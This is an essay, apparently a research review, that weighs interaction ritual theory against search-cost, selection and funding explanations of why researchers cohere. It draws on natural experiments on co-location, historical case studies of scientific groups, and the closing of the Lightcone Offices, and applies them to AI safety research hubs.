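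Others have found more ritual online than Collins expected. DiMaggio, Bernier and colleagues (2019), in a chapter of *Ritual, Emotion, Violence*, a collection on Collins's work, studied online brainstorming events that a huge international company held for its employees. They concluded that, under certain circumstances, online interaction may foster solidarity in much the same way as meeting face to face. In a single sentence on the chapter, Collins accepts that the events matched some patterns of interaction rituals and remarks that the research dates from 2003 and 2004, long before the pandemic. The age of the data doesn't help his case much, since the technology has improved since then. A better reply would be that the participants already shared an employer, a working vocabulary and perhaps colleagues they saw in person. Collins thinks that people find it easier to keep up existing ties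 remotely than to form new ones.

*Beyond Bodily Co-Presence* (2025) challenges the theory more directly. For two months, its researchers interviewed and filmed six players of World of Warcraft, an online game in which groups of players fight together in real time. The players reached a high level of collective effervescence while playing. They also showed all four outcomes that Collins lists, and these persisted for weeks. The researchers conclude that the theory should put less weight on bodily presence.

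A study of six committed players can show that this is possible online, but not how common it is or whether the same six would have bonded more strongly in person. Unlike in most video calls, everyone in the game watches the same fight, has to act in time with the others, and is immediately affected by any player's mistake. This fits the theory as Collins restated it in 2020 much better than the 2004 version.

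The restatement makes the charge of circularity harder to answer, since a defender could credit good focus whenever an online group succeeds and blame the lack of physical presence whenever one fails. A fair test would hold the same recurring meeting in person some weeks and by video in others, and rate how well people attended to one another each time. If presence works only through focus and mood, a video meeting should bond people as well as an equally attentive meeting in person. For AI safety hubs, that would mean that a lively online seminar does more to bond an alignment camp than a quiet shared office does.

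### Solidarity in an emergency, and how long it lasts

Strangers at first became friendlier to one another during the pandemic, which surprised Collins. He had expected the opposite because face masks hide expressions and muffle speech. He estimates that before the pandemic, people greeted one another in fewer than 20% of encounters on his daily walks. In early April 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown, two or three times as many people were out walking, and almost everyone who stepped aside to keep their distance waved or called out a greeting.

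Collins bases his explanation on the sociologist Georg Simmel's idea that conflict with an enemy draws a group together, which he extends to any shared emergency. The waving also kept people from seeming afraid or insulting when they avoided a stranger.

Greetings were already less common by late April, and in May fewer walkers wore masks. Between 10 and 27 June, Collins counted 91 people he passed in residential streets, of whom 23 wore masks, and recorded 15 greetings. In public parks he passed 267 people and recorded three greetings. The rate in the streets, about 16%, was close to his estimate from memory of the rate before the pandemic. He did all the walking in a few middle-class neighbourhoods, parks and seafronts in one part of California.

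Collins says that the data confirmed his forecast, but he states the forecast in two ways. Early in the paper, he expected public solidarity to last one or two months, less than after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because the lockdown banned the assemblies that might have renewed it. In the summary, he expected it to peak at around two or three months and then decline. He reports that the peak came in April, which fits the first version better.

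Both forecasts rest on an older and more careful observation. After September 11, Collins tracked how many Americans displayed flags on their windows and cars. People hesitated for a few days, then the number of flags peaked within two weeks. It stayed there for about three months, during which ceremonies honoured the police officers and firefighters who had died. Newspapers then began to ask whether people could take their flags down, and political argument, which had almost ceased, resumed. By six months the number of flags had fallen by more than half, and it then declined slowly.

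This is a rough guide to how solidarity fades once the occasion for it has passed. It probably overstates how long the feeling lasts, since leaving a flag on the porch takes no effort. The ceremonies may also have kept the number of flags up, so solidarity could fade sooner in a group whose meetings stop abruptly. If a closed research hub followed the same pattern, a survey of its former users after three months might find little change, and one after six months would be much more informative. Collins expects beliefs to last longer than displays. Judging from religious conversion, he guesses that they fall off drastically after one to two years without taking part, which suggests roughly how long a test of the theory would need to wait.

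A shared threat could also explain cohesion in AI safety. Many people in the field believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, and this threat might draw them together whether or not they share an office. The flags suggest that this kind of alarm weakens within months unless something renews it, but new AI models and frightening incidents could renew it as effectively as retreats. Researchers could separate the effects of worry and meeting by comparing equally worried people who meet more or less often.

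### Ideas are harder to test than worship

Gilbert (2016), in *Elias and the Sociology of Ideas*, complained that reviewers had praised Collins's model of intellectual life but that nobody had applied it rigorously to new cases. This complaint would be too harsh if extended to the whole theory, since Draper and Corcoran had already applied it to congregations. But the part about thinkers and their circles matters most for alignment research, and a church survey doesn't test that part.

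Gilbert's own case is the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who produced more than ten major works between 1843 and 1848. Collins connects this output to the lectures of the German philosopher Friedrich Schelling, which Kierkegaard attended until he became too busy writing. Gilbert points out that the lectures disappointed Kierkegaard, and that there is no evidence he ever tried to talk with Schelling. Some of the fragments in Kierkegaard's first major book dated from his early twenties, before the lectures. His Danish contemporaries might have supplied the emotional energy, but Collins counts only canonical philosophers as powerful contacts, and Copenhagen had none. Gilbert calls emotional energy a black box that switches on whenever two philosophers meet.

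Gilbert was arguing for a competing approach, the sociologist Norbert Elias's, and one solitary genius does not disprove a theory about tendencies. The objection still applies to research groups. When two people were in the same place and one later did something remarkable, it is easy to credit their meeting. Sociologists have also not agreed on what to look for in such a meeting. *Between Two Rituals* (2026), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, notes that scholars who use the idea of interaction ritual depict it in radically different ways.

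## Experiments and natural experiments on scientists who share a place

The surveys of congregations could not separate cause from effect. Studies in which chance decides who meets whom can avoid this problem. Researchers at Harvard set up such a study deliberately. The other three studies used a hurricane, an asbestos clean-up and a waiting list for offices, which had much the same effect by accident. Each time, researchers compared pairs that chance had brought together with pairs it had kept apart. All four studies come from economics and management research, and none was designed to test interaction ritual theory. Three concern academics and one concerns start-up companies.

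### Ninety minutes in a room

In the winter of 2011–12, Harvard offered up to $800,000 for research on clinical uses of advanced medical imaging. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three identical evening events, and every application needed at least two investigators. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 402 participants to twelve breakout rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters about their ideas while the other half walked around and talked to them. Then they swapped.

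Afterwards all participants received a booklet with the names, contact details and posters of everyone who had attended on any of the three nights. They therefore had the same written information about people in other rooms as about people in their own, and sharing a room mainly added conversation.

Applications were due about five weeks later. Pairs from the same room applied together 0.28% of the time, compared with 0.16% for pairs from different rooms, a rise of 75%. The estimate is imprecise. It is significant at the 5% level in some versions of the analysis and only at the 10% level in others, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is close to zero. If the central estimate is right, an evening in the same room increased collaboration about a third as much as working in the same hospital did.

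### The search-cost explanation

Choosing a research partner requires knowing a good deal about the candidates. Boudreau and colleagues list complementary skills, current interests, access to money and equipment, free time and personal chemistry. A publication record shows some of this, but seldom a person's present plans or temperament. Finding out takes time, and most candidates will turn out to be unsuitable, so researchers go back to past co-authors or ask somebody down the corridor. At a poster session, they can learn about thirty people in one evening. On this account, the meeting matters because people learn about each other, whether or not they leave feeling more enthusiastic.

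Distance also makes a project harder to carry out, because the partners have to meet, divide up the work and explain complicated things to each other. In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, Catalini (2018) calls these execution costs and describes a way to tell them from search costs. Neighbours who work together because it is easier to run a project next door should stop when one of them is moved away, but they can carry on at a distance if they work together because being close helped them find each other.

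Researchers may also pass over a suitable partner they know about. *Engineering serendipity* treats the preference for similar people as a separate limit on collaboration, because people find dealing with those who share their values more rewarding and less uncertain. This resembles Collins's claim that people drift toward the encounters that give them the most energy.

### A conference that did not happen

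The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) could tell from the published programme who would have been there. They followed the later papers of 17,467 academics who appeared in the programmes of this conference or a similar one in the Midwest between 2009 and 2012. The Midwest meeting, which went ahead every year, served as the comparison.

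In a typical year, about 15.6% of participants later wrote a paper with someone else from the same conference, not counting co-authors they had presented with. The cancellation lowered that chance by 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 16%. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports that the participants were expected to produce 624 joint papers but published 548. The loss was among people from different institutions, presumably because colleagues in the same department could meet anyway.

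People did not publish noticeably fewer papers after the cancellation, and they may have found other co-authors instead. Those co-authors tended to come from closer to home. After a normal conference, a participant's co-authors are less likely than before to be one another's co-authors, and this drop was smaller for people whose conference the storm had cancelled. The evidence for this difference is statistically borderline in the full sample and stronger when people who attended both conferences are excluded. If the result holds, a large general conference draws researchers out of their cliques. An alignment camp that relied on such events to keep its members together might lose some of them to other camps, whereas a workshop for the camp alone could well have the opposite effect.

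### Laboratories that moved because of asbestos

In 1996 France banned asbestos in public buildings, and the Jussieu campus in Paris was full of it. Between 1997 and 2014 a separate public body moved the laboratories in five waves so workers could remove the asbestos. The laboratories often had little notice or say in where they went. Catalini matched their locations to 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one.

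Only 0.4% of pairs of laboratories published together in a given year. Becoming neighbours raised the chance by about 1.5 percentage points, or about three and a half times the average rate. For the 383 new pairs of neighbours, this comes to five or six more pairs publishing together in a typical year. The increase began two years or more after the moves. There was no sign of an increase before them, which suggests that laboratories had not arranged to be placed beside intended partners.

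The campus also shows that comparing neighbours who chose each other can be misleading. Before the clean-up, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as laboratories in different ones. During the moves, when laboratories could no longer choose their neighbours, the advantage shrank to 14% and was not statistically significant. Part of the drop may reflect the time new neighbours needed to start working together, but part of the earlier advantage was probably due to selection. People at research hubs have usually applied to be there, so a simple comparison of insiders with outsiders would be open to the same error.

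There is no clear evidence that laboratories separated by the moves worked together less. One model shows a small rise in collaboration and another shows a fall of about a third in the number of joint papers, but the estimates are noisy and neither is statistically distinguishable from no change. Clancy, whose newsletter What's New Under the Sun reviews research on innovation, discusses the Paris moves and argues that closeness matters a great deal for starting and consolidating relationships and much less afterwards, at least for innovation.

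### Offices from a waiting list

Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied 251 start-ups in one of the largest technology co-working buildings in the United States. When an office became vacant, the managers gave it to the next firm on a waiting list, so firms did not choose their neighbours. The building resembles a research hub, although its tenants were start-ups rather than laboratories. They were small organisations that rented rooms on shared floors and used common kitchens, and about 35% of them left each year.

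The study recorded whether a firm adopted a web technology, such as a tool for tracking errors on its site, that another firm on its floor already used. Across all pairs, this happened 53% of the time. Being within 20 metres of the other firm raised the chance by about 2.5 percentage points. Beyond 20 metres, a firm on the same floor had no more influence than one on a different floor. Kitchens and other common areas extended the range. *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports an effect at 21 to 30 metres only for firms with a common area between them.

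Every Friday the building held a lunch for about 250 people, and the organisers recorded the order in which they arrived. Neighbouring firms attended slightly more lunches together and were more likely to stand close to each other in the queue. Each lunch that both firms in a pair attended was associated with a 4.3-percentage-point higher chance that one adopted a technology from the other. The increase was 9.3 points among neighbours with different team make-up, markets and technology, although such firms were less likely to lunch together.

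This is the closest any of the four studies comes to the daily lunches at a hub like Constellation. But the managers used the waiting list only to assign offices. Firms chose whether to go to lunch, and two firms may have gone together because they already swapped advice, so the evidence about lunches is much weaker than the evidence about offices.

### What a 75% rise amounts to

A figure such as "75% more likely" is hard to interpret without the base rate, meaning how often pairs collaborate anyway. Suppose that each of the twelve rooms at Harvard held 34 people. One room then contains 34 × 33 ÷ 2 = 561 possible pairs, and the twelve rooms contain 6,732. At 0.16%, the rate for pairs in different rooms, about 11 of those pairs would have applied for a grant together. At 0.28%, the rate for pairs in the same room, about 19 did. Sharing a room therefore led to about eight more partnerships,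 or two for every three rooms, and about one participant in 25 gained a partner they would otherwise have missed.

Eight partnerships may still be a good result for three evenings, especially if one of them leads to an important treatment. But more than 6,700 of the possible pairs never applied together, so the evenings fell far short of getting the whole room to work together.

The number of partnerships a 75% rise would add at a hub depends on how many residents would work together anyway. Among 100 residents there are 4,950 possible pairs. If 0.16% of them would work together anyway, a 75% rise adds about six partnerships. If the residents already know one another and 2% of pairs work together, it adds 74. At the rate for the political scientists, about 6 pairs in 100,000, it adds one partnership for every four or five hubs. A hub would have to count its own collaborations before it could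 use any of these percentages to estimate its gain.

The table puts the four studies on one scale. The conference row divides the totals of 548 and 624 by the 8.8 million possible pairs in the 2012 programme.

| Study | What the pair did | Usual rate per 10,000 pairs | Extra pairs from sharing a place | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Applied for a grant together | 16 | 12 | 75% |
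| Campos and colleagues | Wrote a paper together | 0.6 | 0.1 | 14% |
| Catalini | Published together in a given year | 40 | about 150 | about 350% |
| Roche and colleagues | One adopted a technology the other used | 5,300 | 250 | 5% |

The co-working building had the smallest relative effect and the largest absolute one. Copying a neighbour's software is also a far smaller commitment than writing a paper with them, so the rows compare the sizes of the effects but are a poor guide to their value.

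### Telling search costs from ritual

Most of these results would also fit Collins's theory. Two strangers who talk at a poster and enjoy it want to repeat the experience. Personal chemistry, one of the items in the search-cost list, is hard to assign to either explanation. Finding it is part of the search if a meeting reveals chemistry that two people already had, but it is what Collins calls solidarity if the meeting creates it. Either way the rate of collaboration rises, so any evidence that separates the two explanations has to come from the details.

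One such detail is whether people already know each other. If a meeting's value lies in information, it should do little for old colleagues, who have little left to find out about one another, whereas ritual should strengthen their bond too. Campos and colleagues found a significant drop in new co-authorships after the cancelled conference but no significant drop among existing co-authors, which seems to favour search costs. However, the proportional drops were nearly the same, about 13% for new co-authors and 15% for existing ones, and repeat partnerships were rarer, which makes a drop harder to detect. The same study found no sign that the cancellation hurt co-authored conference papers more when two of their authors were in the programme than when only one was, so missing a chance to talk did not visibly harm work already under way.

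Studies conflict on how similarity between fields changes the effect of proximity. In Paris, the effect of becoming neighbours came mainly from laboratories whose topics and reading had little in common. Catalini takes this as support for search costs, since such laboratories knew least about each other. At Harvard, the effect was especially strong for researchers in the same clinical area, which Boudreau and colleagues also take as support for search costs. The findings could be compatible, because a useful introduction needs somebody who is both unfamiliar and relevant, and a medical school and a whole science campus may differ in which of these is scarce. Still, an explanation that can account for opposite results is open to the criticism made of emotional energy, that it fits whatever happens.

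The audience at a panel session listens to the same papers together, which gives it the common focus that Collins requires. Yet cancelling the conference had no detectable effect on participants' chance of coauthoring with someone from their own session. The cancellation's effect was clearest for people in the same broad theme, whom participants would more often have met elsewhere in the building, though it was weaker and not significant among those certain to have been on a panel in person. The Harvard rooms had no common focus, only a few dozen people talking in twos and threes, and there sharing a room did seem to matter. Together, these results suggest that the effect comes from private conversation and the information exchanged in it. A defender of ritual theory could fairly answer that many conference panels are dull and that every good conversation at a poster is a small ritual, but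 this answer gives up the claim that the gathering as a whole produces the effect.

Timing also bears on the question. If emotional energy fades within days, as Collins guessed, little of it would be left five weeks after one evening at Harvard, but a researcher could still remember who had the right scanner. However, a pair might have agreed to apply while they were still enthusiastic, and then kept to the agreement. One meeting was enough at Harvard, while in Paris collaboration appeared only after neighbours had been meeting for at least two years. Publication lags explain some of the delay, but the neighbours' reading habits also converged slowly, which looks more like the result of repeated contact than of a discovery made in the first month.

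A final test is whether ties survive separation. If laboratories keep collaborating after one of them moves across campus, they needed the shared building to find each other but not to stay together. That fits search costs. It does not count strongly against ritual, because Collins also expects existing ties to survive distance, and the campus was small enough for former neighbours to have lunch. Among laboratories with similar topics, however, collaboration did seem to fall after separation, by about two percentage points, though the result is significant only at the 10% level. This exception matters for alignment camps because members of one camp share topics almost by definition, so they resemble these laboratories more than the dissimilar ones whose partnerships lasted.

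Search costs are therefore enough to explain how collaborations start, and the data give little reason to add ritual to the explanation. These designs barely test whether ritual helps people stay committed once they have found one another.

### Loyalty to a school of thought

The four studies counted grant applications, joint papers and software. None asked people which school they belonged to or how strongly they held its ideas. Joint papers are a poor measure of loyalty to a school, because researchers from rival schools can write a paper together to settle a disagreement, and a devoted member may never write with another member. The outcomes also describe pairs of people, while a school is a larger group whose members may hardly know some of the others.

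The reference lists of the Paris laboratories come closest to measuring shared ideas. Catalini compared the literature that each pair of laboratories cited, leaving out anything they had written together. Five or more years after becoming neighbours, laboratories were 20% more similar in what they cited. After separation, pairs that had cited much of the same literature while sharing a building became steadily less similar in what they cited, though their collaboration showed no clear decline.

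This is roughly what the ritual account would predict when a camp stops meeting, with the working relationships surviving and the common outlook disappearing. The same thing would happen if neighbours merely recommended papers to each other. Citations also don't show whether a laboratory cited a work because it admires the approach or because it wants to refute it, or whether anybody minded drifting apart.

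Catalini opens with a recollection from the economist Robert Solow, who had expected to make a career in statistics and probability. Solow's office was near Paul Samuelson's, and after the two began talking regularly, Solow found it "impossible not to find my interests moving" toward economics. He attributed this to the location of the office and to how much they liked each other. Both won the Nobel prize, so their story has survived while those of less successful neighbours have not. But it describes the change that matters most for alignment research, in which a person takes up different problems because of who works nearby.

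A fellowship could test for that change directly by assigning offices at random, recording which research agenda each fellow favoured on arrival, and checking two years later whether fellows had moved toward their office-mates' agendas. To test the role of ritual, it would also need to vary what office-mates did together, for instance by giving only half of the offices a weekly seminar.

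## Case studies of scientific groups that met face to face

Historians and sociologists have followed scientific groups long enough to see loyalty to a set of ideas form and fade. The experiments on collaboration are too short to show this.

### Philosophers and their teachers

Collins developed his account of intellectual life by studying philosophers, some years before he published the general theory. In *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), he reconstructed which philosophers taught, allied with or opposed one another over more than two thousand years in Asia, the Islamic world and the West. He ranked them by how many pages they receive in histories of philosophy. According to Ralph Schroeder's review, the book's 56 network diagrams cover 136 major, 366 secondary and 2,152 minor philosophers.

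The most notable philosophers in these networks usually had well-known teachers or pupils, belonged to a circle of significant contemporaries, or both. Collins counts only about 15 circles that dominated European philosophy between 1600 and 1965. A circle typically had one leader who arranged its material resources and another whose name was associated with its ideas. Marin Mersenne was the organiser in René Descartes's circle, for example, and Bruno Bauer in Karl Marx's. Occasionally one person, such as Goethe, did both jobs.

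Collins infers that the ideas came from encounters between these people, or from arguments they rehearsed in their heads before meeting. Schroeder notes the further claim that neither print nor email has changed this, and that face-to-face contact will remain the basic mechanism of intellectual change.

The argument is that acquaintance must supply something books do not, because eminent philosophers clustered in chains of personal acquaintance both before and after the spread of printing. This pattern is good evidence against the idea of the lone genius, but weaker evidence for what acquaintance itself supplies. Famous teachers could also have picked the ablest pupils, shown them problems that outsiders had not yet heard of, and helped them find paid posts. Any of these would produce the same pattern.

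Some reputations also suggest that texts did more than Collins allows. Baruch Spinoza became known as a great philosopher about a hundred years after his death, and Aristotle became a master in his own right only in medieval Islam and Christendom. The scholars who raised their standing knew only their writings. Collins replies that thinkers whose fame came late had almost always belonged to a major school in their lifetimes. But he adds that they had published copiously, which gives some support to the case for print. These cases better fit the more modest claim that texts can carry ideas across centuries, and the readers' own circles then affect which ideas win followers.

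Reviewers admired the scholarship and questioned parts of the explanation. The sociologist Steve Fuller, who calls Collins the undisputed pioneer of the subject, says the book exposes the sociology implicit in philosophy's official histories. Fuller counts this as a strength, but it is also a source of bias, because a historian who arranges chapters by school, teacher and pupil will tend to give more pages to people who fit the arrangement. Metapsychology's review of *The Sociology of Philosophies* objects that Collins's interaction ritual reduces to the primary group, meaning a small face-to-face group such as a family. The complaint seems fair for this book, since historical records often show who met but seldom whether they shared a focus and a rhythm.

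### Rivals, money and limited attention

Collins found that an argumentative community rarely sustains more than six schools of thought, or fewer than three, for longer than a generation or two. He calls this the law of small numbers. People can follow only so many disputes, and latecomers who start another one find little audience. In *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* (2020), he names limited attention as one reason intellectuals quarrel so bitterly. If the law applies to AI alignment, a camp could hold excellent meetings and still lose followers because its rivals already have people's attention.

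Collins gives money an indirect role. Political and economic changes first strengthen or weaken the institutions that support intellectuals. Expanding schools of thought then split into rival positions, while declining ones merge, sometimes with former enemies. The New York Review of Books compares the outside conditions in his account, such as peace and some freedom of discussion, to oxygen, which a fire needs but which does not start it. By Collins's reasoning, a well-funded camp should be at risk of dividing, whereas the simple money explanation predicts that it will stay together.

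He also treats modern natural science as a partial exception. Since about 1600, scientists have been able to settle disputes and move on to new discoveries, so they come to agree on past results and compete mainly over new ones. Alignment research has no decisive results so far and arguably still resembles philosophy. If so, personal loyalties should matter less in it as decisive results accumulate.

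Collins argues that great doctrines need great imperfections, because problems give followers something to work on. This is a fifth possible explanation of cohesion, along with ritual, search costs, selection and money. A camp may last because its questions keep leading to interesting work, whether or not its members enjoy one another's company.

### How a specialty forms and then disperses

Sociologists began to map research communities in the 1960s. The physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price brought several of them together, including Nicholas Mullins, at a small conference in his office at Yale, as Crane (1989) recalls in *How Scientists Communicate*. They wanted to know whether scientists formed real social groups or only read one another's papers. They concluded that scientists formed invisible colleges, informal networks of researchers who are in touch across institutions. Crane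 calls her own model of how such networks grow "highly speculative" because it dealt with change over time but was based on studies of a single moment. She adds that later work mostly supported it.

Belver Griffith and Mullins proposed in 1972 that change in science comes mainly from what they called coherent groups. *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) describes these as small, highly emotional research groups whose members interact intensely, and around which the larger invisible colleges develop. This description is close to Collins's interaction ritual theory in its emphasis on emotion and frequent contact.

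Mullins had started from the phage group, biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria and who helped to create molecular biology. He later applied the same stages to schools of American sociology. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, sets out the stages:

| Stage | Who is in contact | What marks the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Scattered researchers with short commitments | Little coordinated work and no groups of students |
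| Network | Pairs and threes, whose membership keeps changing | Successful findings attract like-minded people, and later a statement of the programme |
| Cluster | Usually three or more researchers with doctorates, plus students, at one or a few institutions | Members and outsiders often use a name for the group |
| Specialty | People at many institutions, who know some of one another's work | Regular training, and jobs that belong to the specialty |

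A geographic centre matters most at the cluster stage. Members give one another immediate spoken criticism, write papers together and train students, all of which is easier in one building. Mullins thought a cluster also needed an organisational leader, money and some luck, but he suspected that the most important factor was having a new theoretical orientation to guide the research, rather than moving from one problem to the next. On this view, a shared building mainly helps groups that already have a research programme.

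He gives Harvard in the early 1950s as an example of a place that did not produce a single school of thought. Harold Garfinkel and Robert Bellah both trained there under the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Garfinkel went on to found ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations, while Bellah worked within Parsons's tradition of explaining institutions by what they do for society.

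Success then breaks up the cluster. Its students become established and take jobs elsewhere, and the work outgrows one institution. The resulting specialty is more secure but less personal, and Harvey sums up the penalty for success as a lack of community spirit. This complicates any measure of cohesion, because an alignment camp whose members leave one office for posts at several companies and universities might seem to be declining when it is succeeding. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to record where people went and whether they kept working on the same problems.

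Harvey criticizes Mullins for supporting the model's generality with a few unsystematic illustrations and for not trying to explain how money and posts are distributed. Hackett and colleagues write that a group typically begins with researchers in several places working on similar problems without knowing of one another. These researchers discover their common interests through publications, and only then build close contact. This fits the evidence on search costs, except that the researchers read each other's work before they meet.

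### Ecologists on remote islands

In the study of science, the closest match to Collins's theory is John Parker's work on the Resilience Alliance, a group of researchers who developed resilience theory. The theory concerns how much disturbance an ecosystem or a society can absorb before it turns into something different. Parker (2025) observed the group at several sites over fifteen years and published the results as *Island Time*. Collins recommends the book on its publisher's page.

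The meetings were deliberately designed. In *Case Study and Methods* (2025), the book's second chapter, Parker explains that the group's leader, the ecologist C. S. "Buzz" Holling, had developed his own theory of group interaction in earlier collaborations. Holling had also refined a set of social and emotional practices for creative work, which he used again in the Alliance. Members gathered on remote islands, away from their usual jobs and colleagues. Parker attributes their creativity partly to faith in the project, solidarity, fun and episodes of flow, or complete absorption in an activity. The title of Parker's 2012 article with Edward Hackett, "Hot Spots and Hot Moments", refers to the idea that intense feeling concentrates in particular places at particular times.

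In terms of the theory, an island is a barrier to outsiders and removes competing demands on attention. Meeting on one also selects for people willing to spend days there with these colleagues. No similar group met in an ordinary conference hotel for comparison, so it is hard to say how much the islands themselves contributed.

The group's later history is more instructive, because its cohesion failed even though the meetings continued. In *Collapse* (2025), Parker describes the last three island gatherings, when a close group of friends was trying to become a formal organisation without losing its customs and relationships. The group went through what Parker calls secularization, became polarised over its future direction, and finally chose to disband and reorganise. The solidarity of a few friends evidently did not pass easily to an organisation that needed rules, successors and new members.

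A defender of Collins could say that the last meetings had become empty rituals, and the word "secularization" suggests that the group's symbols had lost some of their force. But this explanation is circular unless somebody rated the meetings before the split. Limited attention, a change of generation and disagreement about the science could also have divided the members.

At pivotal moments the group's leaders also asked Parker for guidance based on the research, and Parker reports that the advice shaped their decisions and the group's future. The case therefore partly shows what happens when a group learns a theory about itself. The Alliance's ideas still had followers in 2024, when early-career researchers affiliated with it presented joint work at a conference in Montreal. PECS's *Early Career Researchers Use Multiple Approaches Collaboratively to Strengthen Resilience in Practice* records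 that they produced the work through workshops, in-person meetings and online collaboration, with foundation support.

### Working groups at an ecological centre

The National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis (NCEAS), in Santa Barbara, California, similarly brings together many small teams to combine existing data from different places and fields. Hackett and colleagues describe how working groups of about five to fifteen people at such centres spend several days together on one problem, away from their other duties. Solidarity helps members overcome their initial reluctance to work across disciplines. As trust rises, they can switch between proposing ideas and criticising them. Hackett and colleagues conclude that such groups do in days what takes others months or even years.

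On this account, solidarity makes people more open to criticism from others at the meeting. This does not imply that they become more open to critics who were not there. A team that meets for a few days also has little time to develop a common enemy or an orthodoxy.

In *BioScience*, Stephanie Hampton and Parker reported that face-to-face interaction in groups at the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis (NCEAS) was associated with more peer-reviewed publications, and that groups which included scientists resident at the centre did better still. This is suggestive for research hubs, which mix residents with visitors, but productive groups may have had more reason to keep meeting. Hampton was also the centre's deputy director, according to UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB's National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis*. An earlier NCEAS project, *Ecology transformed?*, proposed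 to study selected working groups through interviews, observation and documents, partly by forming a working group of its own.

NCEAS has hosted over 11,000 researchers and published over 3,500 scientific papers, by its own count in a presentation by Halpern for the centre's thirtieth anniversary. These totals are weak evidence of the effect of meeting, since a team can write an excellent paper in Santa Barbara and never meet again, and nobody knows how many papers the same people would have written if they had stayed at home.

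### The groups that nobody studied

Nearly all these cases share a weakness because scholars mostly picked groups that had already succeeded. Suppose, for example, that 100 groups meet often and 20 rarely meet, and that one in ten of each kind succeeds. Ten of the successful groups will have met often and two will not. A historian who studies only the successes will find that 83% of them met often and might conclude that meeting often caused their success, although it made no difference in this example.

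Mullins recognised that most groups fail and have no lasting effect on their science, but he based his model mainly on groups that had one. Collins's minor philosophers offer some comparison with the major ones, but even they were successful enough for a historian to mention. Another entry in the *Social Research Glossary* criticises work on invisible colleges for failing to explain why such groups arise and tacitly treating them as natural. Murray (1994), in *Theory groups in science*, begins a history of theory groups within North American linguistics. Following a single discipline is more likely to turn up the groups that failed.

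The sociologist Michèle Lamont and two colleagues came closer to a real comparison by studying nine interdisciplinary research networks. Harvard Magazine's *Emotional connections key to successful cross-disciplinary research* reports that the most successful networks were grounded in a group identity, and that emotion mattered at least as much as intellect. But in their own account of the work, Boix Mansilla and colleagues say that participants' own definition of success is partly emotional and social. If feeling like a good group counts towards success, group feeling and success will go together whatever effect the meetings have.

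It also helps to study workplaces that weren't selected for their success. *How Emotions Make Knowledge* (Brunet and Müller, 2025) returns to Müller's interviews with 38 postdoctoral researchers in the life sciences in Austria. Although they belonged to research groups, many kept their ties to colleagues and institutions tentative because they were always weighing how useful those ties would be after they moved on. They competed for scarce permanent posts, published as fast as they could and often avoided risky questions. Fellowships that last a few weeks or months could make people similarly reserved if they expect to be looking for work when the stipend ends.

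## Shared offices in Berkeley and London

Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who ran the Lightcone Offices, told users in January 2023 why they were closing them and later published the messages. Founders disappointed by their groups rarely leave a written explanation. Some passages date from October 2022, before the decision to close. The messages were written in a hurry, but they are more candid than most of what hubs publish about themselves because neither founder was using them to raise money.

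### An office that its founders chose to close

Lightcone opened the offices in August 2021 in WeWork rooms in Berkeley, three weeks after starting on them, and closed them on 24 March 2023. Of the 500 to 600 people who used them, at least 100 had more or less permanent access. Each month Lightcone spent about $70,000 on rent, $35,000 on food and drink and $5,000 on contractors, or around $1,100 for each person with permanent access. Lightcone thought it was paying one and a half times the rent it needed to, because it kept its leases short while it looked for a long-term home. It had meant to move everyone into the Rose Garden Inn, the Berkeley hotel that became Lighthaven, but dropped that plan along with the offices.

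Habryka's main reason was doubt about the effective altruist, rationalist and alignment communities that the offices served. Habryka wrote that the offices were worth running only if these communities were "roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems". The doubts began before November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud. FTX's founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and its charitable fund had paid for some of Lightcone's work. The fraud seemed to Habryka an extreme case of a wider carelessness about honesty. Habryka also feared that people worried about AI had helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had sped up the technology they wanted to slow down.

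If Habryka was right, a well-run office could do harm by strengthening the wrong movement, so the closure is not evidence that the office failed to bind people together. Habryka's more relevant complaint was that many alignment researchers had said they found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment, and that their ideas improved once they left or kept their distance. Habryka did not know whether their work supported this claim, and suspected that some of the gloom was ordinary unhappiness at seeing a familiar community become more professional.

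Pace shared the doubts about the movement and added several about offices. Pace thought running an office commits the hosts to supplying desks and then leaving people alone, which gives them little room to test ways of improving how people argue or what they attempt. Pace also thought someone had to spend at least a fifth of the week in a space, and ideally half, to notice how its culture was changing. Lightcone could not easily do that while renovating a hotel.

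Pace's largest disappointment was that people did little to invest in one another. They did not seem to believe that the person at the next desk could change history. Pace wasn't sure why, but suggested that an office leaves out much of people's lives, such as their socialising. Pace wrote that a common sign of people putting their spirit into something is that they make art about it, such as songs, in-jokes and stories. Soon after the opening, Pace concluded that this would not happen.

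### The offices and the four ingredients

Neither founder mentioned Collins, so interpreting their account through interaction ritual theory is an inference. Still, Pace's test is similar to one Collins might have proposed, since in-jokes and stories are collective symbols.

Bodily presence was strong for a scattered field, but weaker than the totals suggest. Most of the 500 to 600 users were guests or short-term visitors, and a typical MATS fellow stayed for two and a half months. Many tenants also rented private rooms from WeWork, for $1,000 to $6,000 a month depending on the number of desks. Short stays and separate rooms left people fewer chances to build a chain of encounters.

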